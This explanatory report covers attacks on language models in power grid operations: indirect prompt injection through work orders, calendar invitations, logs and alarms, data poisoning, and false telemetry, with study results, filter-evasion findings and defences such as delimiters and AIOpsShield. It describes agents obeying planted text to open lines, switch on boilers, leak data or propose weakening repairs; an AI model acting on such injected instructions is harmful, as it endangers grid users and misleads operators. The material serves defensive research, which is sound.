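# Attacks on language models in power grid energy management: prompt injection, data poisoning and false telemetry

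## How grid operation and language models are connected

An electricity grid must produce almost exactly as much power as its customers draw at every moment. Control centre operators maintain that balance with an energy management system (EMS), software that monitors the grid, estimates its state and helps them dispatch power. Researchers, and more recently a few grid operators, have begun to connect large language models to this software. The models summarise alarms, check maintenance requests and run engineering studies, and in some prototypes they propose or make changes to the network. An attacker can exploit the connection by writing text that the model treats as an instruction, corrupting the data it learns from or looks up, or falsifying the measurements it receives.

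### From a sensor to a command

A substation might receive about 100 megawatts (MW) over one transmission line and send the power onward over two others. Sensors on each line measure current and voltage, and a small computer in the substation converts these measurements into power readings. Every few seconds, the SCADA system (supervisory control and data acquisition) collects the readings, along with alarms and the open or closed status of each breaker. It also carries commands back to the equipment. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also lists maintenance logs and outside weather forecasts among the data SCADA gathers. Engineers call the automatically collected data telemetry. Some telemetry bypasses SCADA. Smart meters report to the utility through the advanced metering infrastructure (AMI), and distributed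 energy resources (DER), such as rooftop solar panels and home batteries, often report through a manufacturer's servers.

Suppose the three meters read 100 MW coming in, and 62 MW and 41 MW going out. More power seems to leave than arrives, which is impossible, so at least one meter is slightly off. State estimation deals with this. The software looks for the set of voltages and flows, across the whole network, that fits all the readings best. Usually it minimises

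$$\sum_i \frac{(z_i - h_i(x))^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

where $z_i$ is a reading, $h_i(x)$ is the value that the network equations predict for that reading if the grid is in state $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is the typical error of the meter. If the three meters are equally reliable and losses are negligible, the best fit here is 101 MW in, and 61 MW and 40 MW out. Each reading is then wrong by 1 MW, an ordinary meter error.

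If the first outgoing meter had reported 92 MW instead of 62, the best fit would be 11 MW away from every reading. Bad-data detection, a statistical test on these differences, would detect the error, and measurements elsewhere in the network would help identify the faulty meter. But the test only detects inconsistent readings, so false data injection uses false readings that are consistent with each other. If an attacker raises the incoming reading and one outgoing reading by 30 MW each, the mismatch is still only 3 MW.

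The EMS passes the estimated state to other programs. Contingency analysis removes one line or generator at a time from a model of the network and checks whether the rest would stay within its limits. Optimal power flow searches for the cheapest generator settings that keep the network within all its limits. In the example, contingency analysis might show that losing one outgoing line would push all 101 MW onto the other, which can carry only 90 MW. The operator sees the warning, consults the operating procedure and decides to lower the output of a generator upstream. SCADA carries the command to the generator, the generator reduces its output, and the next round of telemetry shows the new flows.

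People write a lot of text to support this loop, including requests to take a line out of service, alarm descriptions, shift logs and manuals. In a conventional control room, a person reads this text. The EMS computes on numbers in fixed fields, so a sentence in a maintenance note cannot change a power-flow calculation unless somebody acts on it.

### What a language model receives

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words, digits and punctuation) and produces a continuation one token at a time. The software around the model assembles a new input sequence each time it calls the model. The sequence begins with the system prompt, in which the developer sets out the model's role and rules. Next come the user's request and then anything else the software has fetched.

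One example is GridMind, a prototype from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States whose designers have published how it works. Its system prompt includes the rule "Never fabricate solver outputs; always call tools for numerical data" (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025, *GridMind*). When a user asks the system to raise the load at one point in a test network to 50 MW, the model first consults a stored record of the network's current state. It then writes a tool call, a structured request that names a program and its inputs. Ordinary software runs the program, in this case an optimal power flow solver, and checks that the solution converged and that power balances to within a small tolerance. The results go back into the model's input, and the model writes a summary for the user.

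A language model that can call tools and act on what they return is an agent. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, describe the usual design as a loop in which the agent observes its environment, reasons about it, acts, and updates its memory before the next round. They point out that, unlike a model that answers one question and stops, an agent can accumulate errors over the rounds and take actions that can't be undone.

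Two ways of connecting language models to documents and tools recur in grid systems. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the model's input, so an answer about a switching procedure can draw on the utility's own manual. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard that lets models discover and call external tools. *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies* (2026) connects agents to PSS®E, a commercial grid simulator from Siemens. Established simulation tools do the calculations, and the agents are responsible for running them in the right order.

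The model receives all of this material, including the system prompt, the operator's question, a paragraph from a manual and the output of a solver, as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark the boundaries with special tokens and train models to give the system prompt more weight. This makes the model more likely to treat a retrieved paragraph as information, but it can still treat the paragraph as an order. In a SCADA protocol, by contrast, a code in a fixed position identifies each message as a reading or a command, and no value in a reading can turn it into a command. Rafy (2026) writes in *TwinGridShield*, a proposal for checking the actions of grid agents, that the separation of data and instructions remains unresolved as long as both arrive as tokens.

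In Rafy's example of the consequence, someone alters a work order to instruct the agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The agent writes a well-formed command that names a real line and a permitted action. Software that checks only the format of commands accepts it, and opening the line may overload neighbouring lines or cut off part of the network.

### Where the attacks enter

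The tampered work order is an example of prompt injection, in which a model treats text as an instruction even though its author had no authority to give one. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the text is inside material that the model was asked to read. The indirect form is the more pressing concern in a control centre, because few outsiders can open a chat with the assistant but many can write text that the assistant will read. Rafy lists equipment descriptions, vendor documents, tickets, alarm annotations and retrieved records as possible carriers. An attacker who can write to one of these does not need access to the EMS.

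Data poisoning means planting false or malicious material in a model's training data or in a document store it retrieves from. This may happen months before the effect appears. The model may then be generally wrong about some subject, or it may have a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor because it is unlikely to include the trigger.

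In a manipulated telemetry attack, the attacker alters measurements, status signals or logs. The model may then follow its legitimate instructions and reason well but still recommend the wrong action, because its data describe the grid incorrectly. False data injection is the form of this attack designed to get past bad-data detection. A filter that searches for suspicious wording will not catch false voltage readings that look plausible. Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) reports that the laboratory of Saman Zonouz, who works on power system security, has demonstrated in several studies that false or manipulated data can trick AI systems.

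The following diagram traces the path from measurement to command, with the entry points on the right.

```
Field sensors, smart meters, DER
        |              <-- manipulated telemetry
        v
SCADA and other data links
        |              <-- manipulated telemetry
        v
State estimation and bad-data detection
        |
        v
Language model         <-- prompt injection: requests, notes,
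        |                  alarm text, documents, tool results
        |              <-- data poisoning: training data,
        |                  document store
        v
Advice to an operator, or a tool call
        |
        v
Command through SCADA to equipment
```

A real attack can fall into more than one of these categories. An alarm message with a free-text field is part of the telemetry, but if the field contains an instruction and the model follows it, the mechanism is prompt injection. A forged procedure poisons the document store that holds it, and may also contain an injected instruction. For a defender, the type of failure is more useful to know than the channel, because it determines the defense. If the model followed an injected instruction, the remedy is to limit what text can make it do, whereas a false voltage reading calls for a second, independent measurement.

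### From adversarial examples to language models

Attacks on machine learning in power grids predate language models. Engineers have proposed learning methods for grid problems since the 1970s, and some were built into operational software. Zhang and colleagues cite the European iTesla project, which used decision trees, a simple kind of classifier, to help judge whether the continental transmission network would stay stable after a disturbance.

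In 2018 Chen and colleagues asked whether such models could withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker changes slightly to force a wrong output. Zhang and colleagues credit them with being the first to raise this question for the grid. Chen and colleagues targeted neural networks that classified power quality disturbances and predicted the energy use of buildings. Other researchers applied the method to load forecasting, where small errors in weather data can lead a utility to schedule too little generation. A customer can try to evade a model that detects electricity theft by shaping false meter readings to resemble those of an honest household, and an intruder can do much the same with network traffic to evade an intrusion detector.

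These attacks, known as evasion, change the inputs of a trained model. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker adds or relabels training examples so that a model trained on them performs badly on the cases the attacker cares about. Both are harder on a grid than on photographs. An altered photograph only has to fool the human eye, but Zhang and colleagues stress that altered grid data must also obey physical laws and get past the detectors already in place.

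Language models relax some of these constraints. An attacker can only change the values in a forecasting model's fixed set of numerical inputs, but can give a language model any sentence, including one unrelated to its task. An attacker who writes a persuasive line in a work order doesn't need to know how the model works internally or produce a physically consistent set of false measurements.

A utility also has less control over a language model's training data than over a load forecaster's, because a load forecaster learns mostly from the utility's own records. By contrast, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built GAIA, a language model for power dispatch, on LLaMA2, a general model from Meta. They trained it further on 160,000 examples, 85 per cent from simulated dispatch problems and 15 per cent from textbooks, papers, industry regulations and online sources such as Wikipedia. OpenAI's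 GPT-4 wrote many of the questions and answers and then reviewed their quality. A utility that adopted GAIA would therefore depend on Meta's pretraining data, public web pages and GPT-4's output, and could inspect little of this itself. Nobody has reported poisoning in GAIA.

The last change is that an agent's output can be a command that other software executes. With a theft detector, the output is a score, and a person decides whether to send an inspector.

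### Systems that answer and systems that act

GAIA is trained to give text answers about generator adjustment, monitoring of operating limits and black start (restoring a grid after a total blackout). Rafy classes it as a system that executes actions, but Cheng and colleagues describe a model that takes a question and grid data and gives a dispatcher an answer. On Zhou, Zhao and colleagues' *ElecBench* (2024), a benchmark for language models in power dispatch, GAIA's largest version scored 5.9 out of 10 for factual accuracy on dispatch questions, compared with 5.6 for LLaMA2 and 7.4 for GPT-4. GPT-4 also did the scoring, which may have given some advantage to a model trained on its phrasing.

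ChatGrid visualises grid data and answers questions about it, and Rafy marks it as unable to act. eGridGPT is also advisory but is meant for the control room. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation from a US national laboratory, describes an assistant that combines language models with grid simulations and makes recommendations to operators. One intended use is sorting alarms when they arrive at 1,000 an hour, too many for anyone to read carefully. An attack on an advisory system like these has to mislead the operator, either by hiding information or by making bad advice look sound.

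The models in GridMind, Grid-Agent and PowerAgent can act by calling tools that change something. *PFAgent* (2026), which presents another such system, defines a power-system agent as one that turns study objectives in plain language into permissible simulator actions and results that an engineer can audit. Grid-Agent uses several cooperating agents to repair violations of operating limits, and *Grid-Agent* (2025) reports tests on standard IEEE and CIGRE benchmark networks. PowerAgent is an open-source project that appeared on GitHub in 2025. Its companion, PowerMCP, links models to power-system software through MCP.

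In the published experiments, these agents act on a simulated grid. Jin and colleagues ran GridMind on IEEE test networks of 14 to 300 nodes, using an open-source solver on a local machine. When GridMind opens a line, it edits a data structure and does not operate a physical breaker. The agent for optimal power flow solved the 118-node case every time with several OpenAI models and one from Anthropic. This is good evidence that leaving the arithmetic to a solver works, but not that the system is secure, because a solver computes just as accurately for a request that an attacker inserted.

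Moving an agent from a simulator to real equipment would require little change in software, since the agent would write the same kind of tool call and only the program receiving it would differ. Rafy found no report that GAIA, PowerAgent or GridMind runs a fixed check on the physical consequences of each action before releasing it. For Grid-Agent, he lists a sandbox, a protected environment for trying out actions, that involves a language model. Lacking a fixed check is reasonable for research tools on test networks but would be a serious gap in any system with access to SCADA.

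### What grid operators use

Utilities use AI most for routine tasks. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, names demand forecasting and the ranking of maintenance jobs, much of which does not require a language model. But the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools that support control room operators in real time, according to Larson (2026) in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

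The best-documented trial of a language model in grid operations is at the California Independent System Operator, which runs the high-voltage grid for most of the state. Transmission owners, power plants and utilities send it hundreds of requests a day to take equipment out of service, and its staff check each one against procedures, past outages and simulations. The software company Open Access Technology International (OATI) supplies the pilot tool, Genie. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes one agent that scans the requests, including their free-form notes, for operational keywords and flags discrepancies. Another agent searches for similar past outages, and others compile nightly reports. OATI trained the models on the grid operator's historical outages, procedures and internal dictionary, and runs them in its own data centres, so the data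 stay inside its network. This protects confidentiality but does not control the content of the notes, which outside companies write and the models read.

In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, two of the grid operator's own technology staff, describe Genie as a combination of RAG and several agents that only makes suggestions and leaves the final decision to human operators. Their account is more cautious than Latitude Media's article, in which an OATI executive presents California as the first state to actively manage power outages with AI.

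The pilot's progress is less clear. In July 2025 operators were testing four agents one at a time, and OATI hoped to have the tool inside the outage management application by December. Government Technology reported a looser target of early 2026 and noted that the grid operator would set its own criteria for success. At the end of 2025, *California ISO 2025 Year in Review*, by the grid operator's chief executive, Mainzer (2025), listed the pilot among the year's completed control-centre upgrades. *Here, at last*, a session at the DISTRIBUTECH industry conference in February 2026, was due to cover Genie's "deployment in an operation environment". California ISO's review of 2026 mentions investment in "artificial intelligence readiness" and being positioned to adopt future technology, which sounds more like preparation than heavy reliance. None of these accounts gives measured results or establishes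 whether Genie is now part of routine work.

If an attack on such a tool succeeded, the utility might have trouble finding out. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not trace what an AI system had read, what it had done as a result, and why. An investigator who suspects an injected instruction needs that record, including the specific note or document that was in the model's input when it gave its advice.

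## Reports and messages written by outsiders

Utilities read a lot of text from people they don't know, including customers' reports of outages and fallen lines, messages from contractors, and news of accidents at wind farms. Automatic sorting of such text is older than language models. *Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid* (Li, Yang and Sun, 2024) cites a 2016 system that detected outages from Twitter messages. Earlier classifiers needed labelled data and training. A language model is easier to set up because it needs only a paragraph of instructions, but it also lets every sender write into the model's input.

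### Sorting public messages

Li and colleagues gave five models 423 short messages from public news and asked whether each one reported an incident at a renewable energy site. A turbine blade falling on a worker counts, but a truck knocking over a utility pole doesn't because no renewable site is involved. The messages came from an earlier dataset, which the researchers narrowed by hand. The models classified between 88.9% and 93.8% of the unaltered messages correctly, slightly better than the 88.5% of a classifier that other researchers had trained for the task.

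In this threat model, the attacker can alter legitimate messages on their way to the language model, for example by intercepting them. The attacker knows roughly what the model is for, perhaps from a news article or the utility's user agreement, but never sees its answers. The attacker aims to mislead operators, for instance by getting the model to classify a blackout report as a thank-you letter.

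To simulate this, the researchers appended a short instruction to every message. One version told the model to answer yes, another to answer no, and a third to reverse the answer it would have given. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Unaltered messages | Told to answer yes | Told to answer no | Told to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 89.1 | 47.7 | 52.2 | 33.5 |
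| GPT-4 | 93.8 | 48.9 | 52.2 | 43.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 88.9 | 47.8 | 52.2 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 90.1 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 34.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.8 | 48.0 | 52.2 | 35.0 |

A score of 48% or 52% comes from the make-up of the test set and doesn't show that a model can still recognize incidents. The published figures imply that 202 of the 423 messages reported incidents and 221 did not. A program that ignored the messages would therefore score 52.2% by always answering no, or 47.8% by always answering yes. All five models scored exactly 52.2% when told to answer no, and none of them found any incidents.

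When told to answer yes, GPT-4 did so for 418 of the 423 messages. Of those 418, 202 (48.3%) were incidents, compared with 47.8% of all messages, so a "yes" raised the probability of an incident by only about half a percentage point. On unaltered messages, 94% of the model's "yes" answers were correct. Gemini 2.0 resisted the instruction a little better and still rejected 49 of the 221 irrelevant messages.

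The reversal attack worked less completely. A perfect reversal would have lowered GPT-4's score from 93.8% to 6.2%, but the score fell only to 43.4%. Its error rates show that the instruction made it flag nearly everything. It changed its answer to yes on all the irrelevant messages, but still answered yes to 184 of the 202 real incidents.

In a real inbox, accuracy would be a poor way to detect an attack. If one message in a hundred reports an incident, a model that an attacker has forced to always answer no would be 99% accurate, perhaps more accurate than before the attack. A utility would do better to track the share of real incidents that the model finds, for instance by periodically giving it test messages with known answers.

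The two simpler attacks also require different access. An outsider who wants a false alarm can make up an incident report, so an injected instruction adds little. Hiding a real incident is more damaging, but the attacker must insert text into messages that other people wrote. Li and colleagues assumed the attacker could do this and altered every message, which is close to the worst case. Their test also had no human reader, who would probably have noticed the odd sentence at the end, and no grid that a wrong label could affect. A utility would normally learn of a large blackout from SCADA and its smart meters anyway. The labels matter more for problems that sensors may miss, such as a cracked turbine blade.

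### The same kind of attack on newer models

These results are dated, since GPT-3.5 came out in 2022 and the newest of the five models in late 2024. No one seems to have repeated the experiment with grid messages on current models, but Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a close equivalent in November 2026, reported in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*. They asked three recent language models (OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash) to file news articles under one of four topics, and added text that named a wrong topic. They counted a hijack when a model returned that topic for an article it would otherwise have filed under a different one.

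A plain note that presented the wrong topic as already verified made gpt-6-luna give that topic for 60 to 65% of articles, and the other two models for 23 to 31%. That is some improvement on the 2024 models, which all answered no every time they were told to. But adding one sentence claiming that the label was certain raised the rate to 99% or more on all three newer models.

Several obvious safeguards failed against this stronger note. Sending the classifier's least confident answers to a person for review missed 95 to 100% of the hijacks when the threshold was set to flag about 5% of normal articles. A second language model, given the same note, chose the same wrong topic at least 99% of the time. A brief warning not to follow instructions in the article left the hijack rate at 99 to 100%.

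The defense that worked was to put markers around the article and state explicit rules that everything between them was data. With the rules in the system message, the stronger note succeeded on only 1 to 3% of articles, and accuracy on normal articles barely changed. When Yao and colleagues put the same rules after the question on gpt-6-luna, the note succeeded 33% of the time, and a text that imitated the closing marker succeeded 89% of the time. That imitation succeeded only 3 or 4% of the time when the rules were in the system message.

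The system prompt that Li and colleagues published has no such rule, so part of the collapse they measured may be due to their bare prompt. Still, Yao and colleagues tested the markers against only three handwritten texts, and a determined attacker would try more. If a success rate of 1 to 3% held at a utility, an attacker who inserted text into 1,000 storm reports could expect to misdirect 10 to 30 of them.

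Yao and colleagues also tested two models that their makers offer only for choosing among fixed options. On one of these, Microsoft-Decision-1, the brief warning that failed on the general models completely blocked both notes. But without the warning, a wording the researchers found by automated search hijacked the model 95% of the time. A utility can't assume that a safeguard that works on one model will work on its replacement.

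### Confidential data in an assistant's prompt

In their second experiment, Li and colleagues imagined a control-centre assistant that holds raw metering data but may give out only summaries. They put a table in the system prompt listing each utility's name, state and number of remotely read meters. They ran 100 trials on each of the five models, with different rows of data.

Every model refused every direct request for the full table. When the researchers reworded the request to look like a question about output format, every model disclosed everything in all 100 trials. A utility that tested its assistant only with direct requests would have concluded that the data were safe.

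The leaked table contained only public data from the US Energy Information Administration. The attacker must also be able to question the assistant and read its replies, so Li and colleagues mainly consider insiders. However, a badly configured customer chatbot would give outsiders the same opportunity.

The assistant was vulnerable because its input contained the data and only an instruction protected them. An instruction makes disclosure less likely, but it isn't an access control. If users should see only totals, ordinary software can compute them, check which ones the user may see, and pass only those to the model, so that no rewording of the request can extract the rest.

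Attackers can sometimes extract private data without conversing with the assistant themselves. According to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026), the security company Miggo found that text in the description of a calendar invitation could make Google's assistant Gemini leak private meeting details. The attacker only had to send the invitation, and a routine question from the victim about the day's schedule could then trigger the leak. The attack no longer works.

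### Calendar invitations that switched on a boiler

An invitation can also make an assistant operate equipment. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes 14 attack scenarios against Gemini assistants, most of them demonstrated on the production versions. In three of the scenarios, Gemini turned on a boiler, opened windows and switched on lights in an apartment.

The attack on the boiler began with a calendar invitation whose title contained an instruction. The attacker needed the victim's email address and a calendar that accepted the attacker's invitations. Once the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, a calendar agent fetched the titles and passed them to the orchestrator, the model that plans the work and calls the other agents. When the user thanked Gemini for the answer, the orchestrator called the agent for home devices, which turned on the boiler.

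Google had tried to prevent this by letting only the orchestrator start another agent and by keeping each agent's working context private. But the orchestrator needed the calendar agent's output to answer the user, and that output included the instruction. The orchestrator then made the call itself, which the rules allowed. A utility assistant that reads outside requests and can call control tools would have the same weakness if it relied on these restrictions.

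Nassi and colleagues attacked only their own accounts and recorded the attacks on video. They give no success rates, so their work shows that the attacks were possible but not how often they would have succeeded in other people's homes.

The researchers reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to fix it. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes the defences: classifiers that filter out malicious instructions, reminders to the model to stick to the user's task, removal of suspicious links, and requests for the user's confirmation before risky actions. In a statement printed with the study, Google thanked the researchers and said it had rerun their attacks, with many variations, to check the fixes. It also called the scenarios "theoretical", although they are shown on video.

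How much such defences help is harder to say. Nassi and colleagues estimated it with a scoring method adapted from car security. They rated the attack from 0 to 3 on six factors, where a higher score means an easier attack: equipment, expertise, window of opportunity, knowledge, preparation time and user interaction. The average is the likelihood score. By their criteria it was

$$\frac{3+2+3+2+3+2}{6} = 2.5$$

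before any defences, which they class as very likely. With a full set of defences they put it at

$$\frac{1+1+3+0+0+2}{6} \approx 1.17$$

which counts as unlikely, and the risk from the boiler attack fell from high to low. The second set of scores is a judgement. It assumes that an attacker would now need AI expertise, a cluster of expensive processors, inside knowledge of the defences and months of work. The result is also only just under the cut-off of 1.2. One more point on any factor would raise the boiler risk to medium.

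Events soon suggested that the estimate was optimistic. Yair bypassed Google's new defences using ordinary message notifications, and could again reach home devices. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* dates his report to August 2025 and Google's patch to mid-November. Google's defences were not exactly the set that the study had scored, but the bypass did not require a cluster of processors. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack. Google's own security team no longer presents indirect prompt injection as a problem that it can finish solving, and Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

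### From one boiler to a power grid

Switching one household boiler makes no difference to a grid, but switching a very large number of appliances at the same moment can affect it. Engineers call this a load-altering attack. The European grid runs at a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz), which drops when demand exceeds generation. Reserve plants and batteries respond automatically within seconds. If the frequency still falls to 49 Hz, protection equipment starts to disconnect customers.

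*Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker in continental Europe would have to control between 2 and 3.5 times the fast reserve to reach that point, depending on demand at the time. The reserve is about 3,000 megawatts, so the attacker would need 6,000 to 10,500 megawatts. *Data-Driven Detection and Identification of IoT-Enabled Load-Altering Attacks in Power Grids* (2021) assumes that an air conditioner uses 2 kilowatts. At 2 kilowatts per appliance, the attacker would need 3 to 5 million appliances, all off beforehand and then switched on together. Mirai, a well-known network of hijacked internet devices, had at most 600,000 devices.

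Reaching many homes might be easier than turning on their boilers at the same time, since sending another invitation takes almost no effort. The boiler came on only after its owner had asked about the calendar and then thanked the assistant, and people do that at different times of day. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which analyses another of the calendar attacks, notes that activation is not guaranteed even when the user asks, and that the attacker has no channel for sending later commands. If the attack worked in a million homes and the boilers came on evenly over 12 hours, demand would rise by less than 3 megawatts a minute, which normal dispatch could easily follow.

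*Analysis of IoT-Based Load Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) points out that automatically disconnecting some customers can prevent a synchronised attack from causing a large blackout, although the attack might still split the grid or leave those customers without power. Small grids have less margin to absorb an attack. Ten thousand appliances add up to 20 megawatts, which would be negligible in continental Europe but could exceed the entire demand of a microgrid, a local network that can run on its own.

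Timing would be less of an obstacle if one model controlled many homes. Researchers are already working on parts of such a system. The prototype in *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (2026) lets a language model choose and commit appliance schedules directly, but only for a single household. *LLM-Mediated Demand Response Coordination in Smart Microgrids* (2026) simulates a model that sends messages asking many households to cut consumption at peak times. If a service combined the two, an attacker would have to mislead only one model, and its schedules would synchronise the homes' appliances. Such a service would need a hard limit, enforced outside the model, on how much load the model could switch at once.

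The UK plans cyber security rules for organisations that operate large electrical loads, such as firms that charge electric vehicles. *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (2025) notes that the government must first know how much load causes unsafe swings in frequency, because that determines which firms the rules should cover.

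## Logs and alarms that carry instructions

A log can contain a stranger's words just as a customer's message can, though it looks safer because a machine wrote it. If someone asks a website for a page that doesn't exist or tries to log in under an invented name, the server records the address or name they typed. Engineers need these details to find faults, so a good logging system keeps them exactly as they came in. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) also says that cloud providers should record such text faithfully. But if other software passes the log to a language model, the model reads the stranger's words as evidence and may also follow them as instructions.

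A malicious request can still reach an AI agent after a firewall blocks it, if the firewall logs the request's text. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes a demonstration at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2026. A firewall blocked a request and logged it word for word. When an analyst later asked an AI agent to review the event, the agent carried out the instruction in the log. Tenet, the security company behind the demonstration, says this worked nine times out of ten, but it also sells protection against such attacks. Slides from a 2026 talk at the Black Hat security conference mention real injections aimed at AI tools for security analysis, but also include the question of how realistic the threat is.

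### False diagnoses for a repair agent

In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked agents that diagnose faults in IT systems and then recommend or carry out repairs. They released the first version of the paper in August 2025 and the final version for USENIX Security 2026.

An agent of this kind usually starts work when an alert goes off. It reads error logs, performance figures and records of individual requests, then submits a diagnosis and a fix. The attacker in the study could use only the target's public interface, such as its website, and didn't know which model the agent used or which parts of a request the logs would keep.

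The attacker's program sent many faulty requests, each with a short text in fields that a visitor can set. Some of the resulting error messages included the text, and the burst of errors triggered the alert that started the agent. The text gave a plausible but false cause for the errors and recommended what looked like a repair but would weaken the system, such as returning a program to an older version that has a known security hole.

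Pasquini and colleagues tested this attack on three demonstration applications, with two agent designs, two OpenAI models and three harmful repairs. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for a total of 180 trials. An attack counted as successful if another language model judged that the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's. The researchers checked 20 of these verdicts by hand and found no mistakes.

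| Trials | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 90 |
| Social network application | 97 |
| Online shop | 92 |
| Hotel booking application | 82 |
| Agents using GPT-4o | 96 |
| Agents using GPT-4.1 | 84 |

In the final version, these rates imply 18 failures, but a separate breakdown lists 20, which would make the overall rate 89%.

The hotel application was the hardest target because the attacker's text could reach the agent only through logged web addresses, where codes replaced spaces and many punctuation marks and garbled the text. In the online shop, 100 faulty requests left just five or six log entries containing the text, but the attack worked in 92% of trials because the agent needed to read just one of them.

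GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4o at detecting that repair advice did not belong in an error message. But the attack still succeeded 82% of the time when GPT-4.1 was used with the more elaborate agent design. It also worked in 11 of 15 trials in which the agent inspected the system on a schedule rather than in response to an alert. Both models are now more than a year old.

The researchers tried ten well-known wordings of ordinary prompt injections in the setting that had been easiest to attack, and none worked. In just over half of these runs, the agent identified the text as malicious. The false diagnosis did better because the agent's task was to find a cause and a fix, and the log contained both.

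A human reviewer might also miss the error. The agents often added true details that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the server software. These details made the false diagnosis and the bad advice look better researched than they were, although Pasquini and colleagues did not test this on human reviewers.

### Why filters missed the text

Pasquini and colleagues ran three general-purpose injection filters on every line the agent read. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 missed all the false diagnoses, and DataSentinel, from academic researchers, missed 85% of them. None flagged a harmless line. The filters check for suspicious commands, and a recommendation to install a different software version is normal in IT work.

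Log formatting can also hide more direct instructions from filters. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) put 32 attack texts into realistic cloud logs. Microsoft's filter caught one and Google's caught none, but both detected the same texts without the surrounding log. Amazon's filter did not inspect the results of tool calls. A utility that tests a filter on isolated attack sentences may therefore greatly overestimate how well the filter will work in use.

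### Replacing a stranger's words with a label

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes everything an outsider could have written, without trying to judge whether it is malicious.

Before the agent goes into service, the defender sends their own system faulty requests that have a unique marker word in every field, then searches the logs for the marker. An outsider can write to the log wherever the marker appears. For each such type of log entry, a language model drafts a pattern that separates the outsider's text from the rest, and software checks that the pattern works.

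While the agent is running, AIOpsShield compares each log entry with these patterns before the agent reads it. In a record of a failed login, for example, it might replace the attempted username with "User#12". The same username always gets the same label, so the agent can still detect that one user failed to log in 50 times. The original log stays intact for human investigators.

The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 patterns. When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. To test whether AIOpsShield made an agent less effective, they gave it 12 diagnosis and repair tasks, three times each, with no attack under way. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. But the 12 tasks involved only two kinds of fault, a wrongly configured port and a missing database user. AIOpsShield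 might reduce the agent's success more when the clue to a fault is in the user's input, such as an unusual character in a name that crashes a program.

AIOpsShield protects only the fields that the defender found during setup. It may fail on messages without a regular structure, and it does not protect against malicious tools or other poisoned sources. Pasquini and colleagues recommend that a person check the patterns.

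Manivannan and Alharthi propose a less drastic version for cloud logs. They would separate the fields the provider generates, such as the time and the account, from those the client supplies. The software would shorten the client's fields and mark them as data before the model reads them, and would never use them in raw form to link events. Their prototype links events using only the provider's fields but does not implement the rest.

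### Security logs and the weakness of summaries

A language model that assists security analysts can't avoid hostile text, because much of what it reads comes from attackers. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested one small model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, in this role. They asked it to label log entries, summarise them or recommend a response. Each condition used 200 synthetic log entries, 120 of which recorded attacks such as password guessing. They added a prompt injection to one field of every attack entry.

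The study compared four kinds of injection. The first was a direct command to disregard the model's instructions. The second was a false claim of authority, such as a statement that an administrator had already cleared the entry. The third was a fake end to the log, followed by a verdict of "benign". The fourth was an instruction disguised as encoded data.

There were also four levels of defence. At the lowest level, the software only listed the fields. Structured prompting put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted. Sanitising added a keyword filter that blanked out suspicious phrases. Constrained output used structured prompting and limited the model to a fixed set of answers. With three tasks, this made 48 conditions.

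The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of the two effective kinds of injection. An injection succeeded if the model gave a benign label, wrote a summary that hid or played down the attack, or advised taking no action.

| Defence | False authority: labels | False authority: summaries | False authority: advice | Forged ending: labels | Forged ending: summaries | Forged ending: advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
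| None | 68 | 49 | 34 | 17 | 96 | 39 |
| Structured prompt | 15 | 44 | 11 | 17 | 75 | 37 |
| Sanitised fields | 22 | 35 | 21 | 22 | 27 | 8 |
| Constrained output | 33 | 24 | 20 | 16 | 38 | 10 |

The blunt override never changed a label, and it affected at most 15% of summaries. The imitation of encoded data never worked. Pandey and Bhujang think the override failed because developers have trained models against that familiar phrase. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the failure of the ten standard wordings in the repair-agent study. Their simple simulator, built from older published results, predicted that overrides would change 92% of labels when no defense was in place. A utility that tests its assistant only with old attack phrases could wrongly conclude that it is safe.

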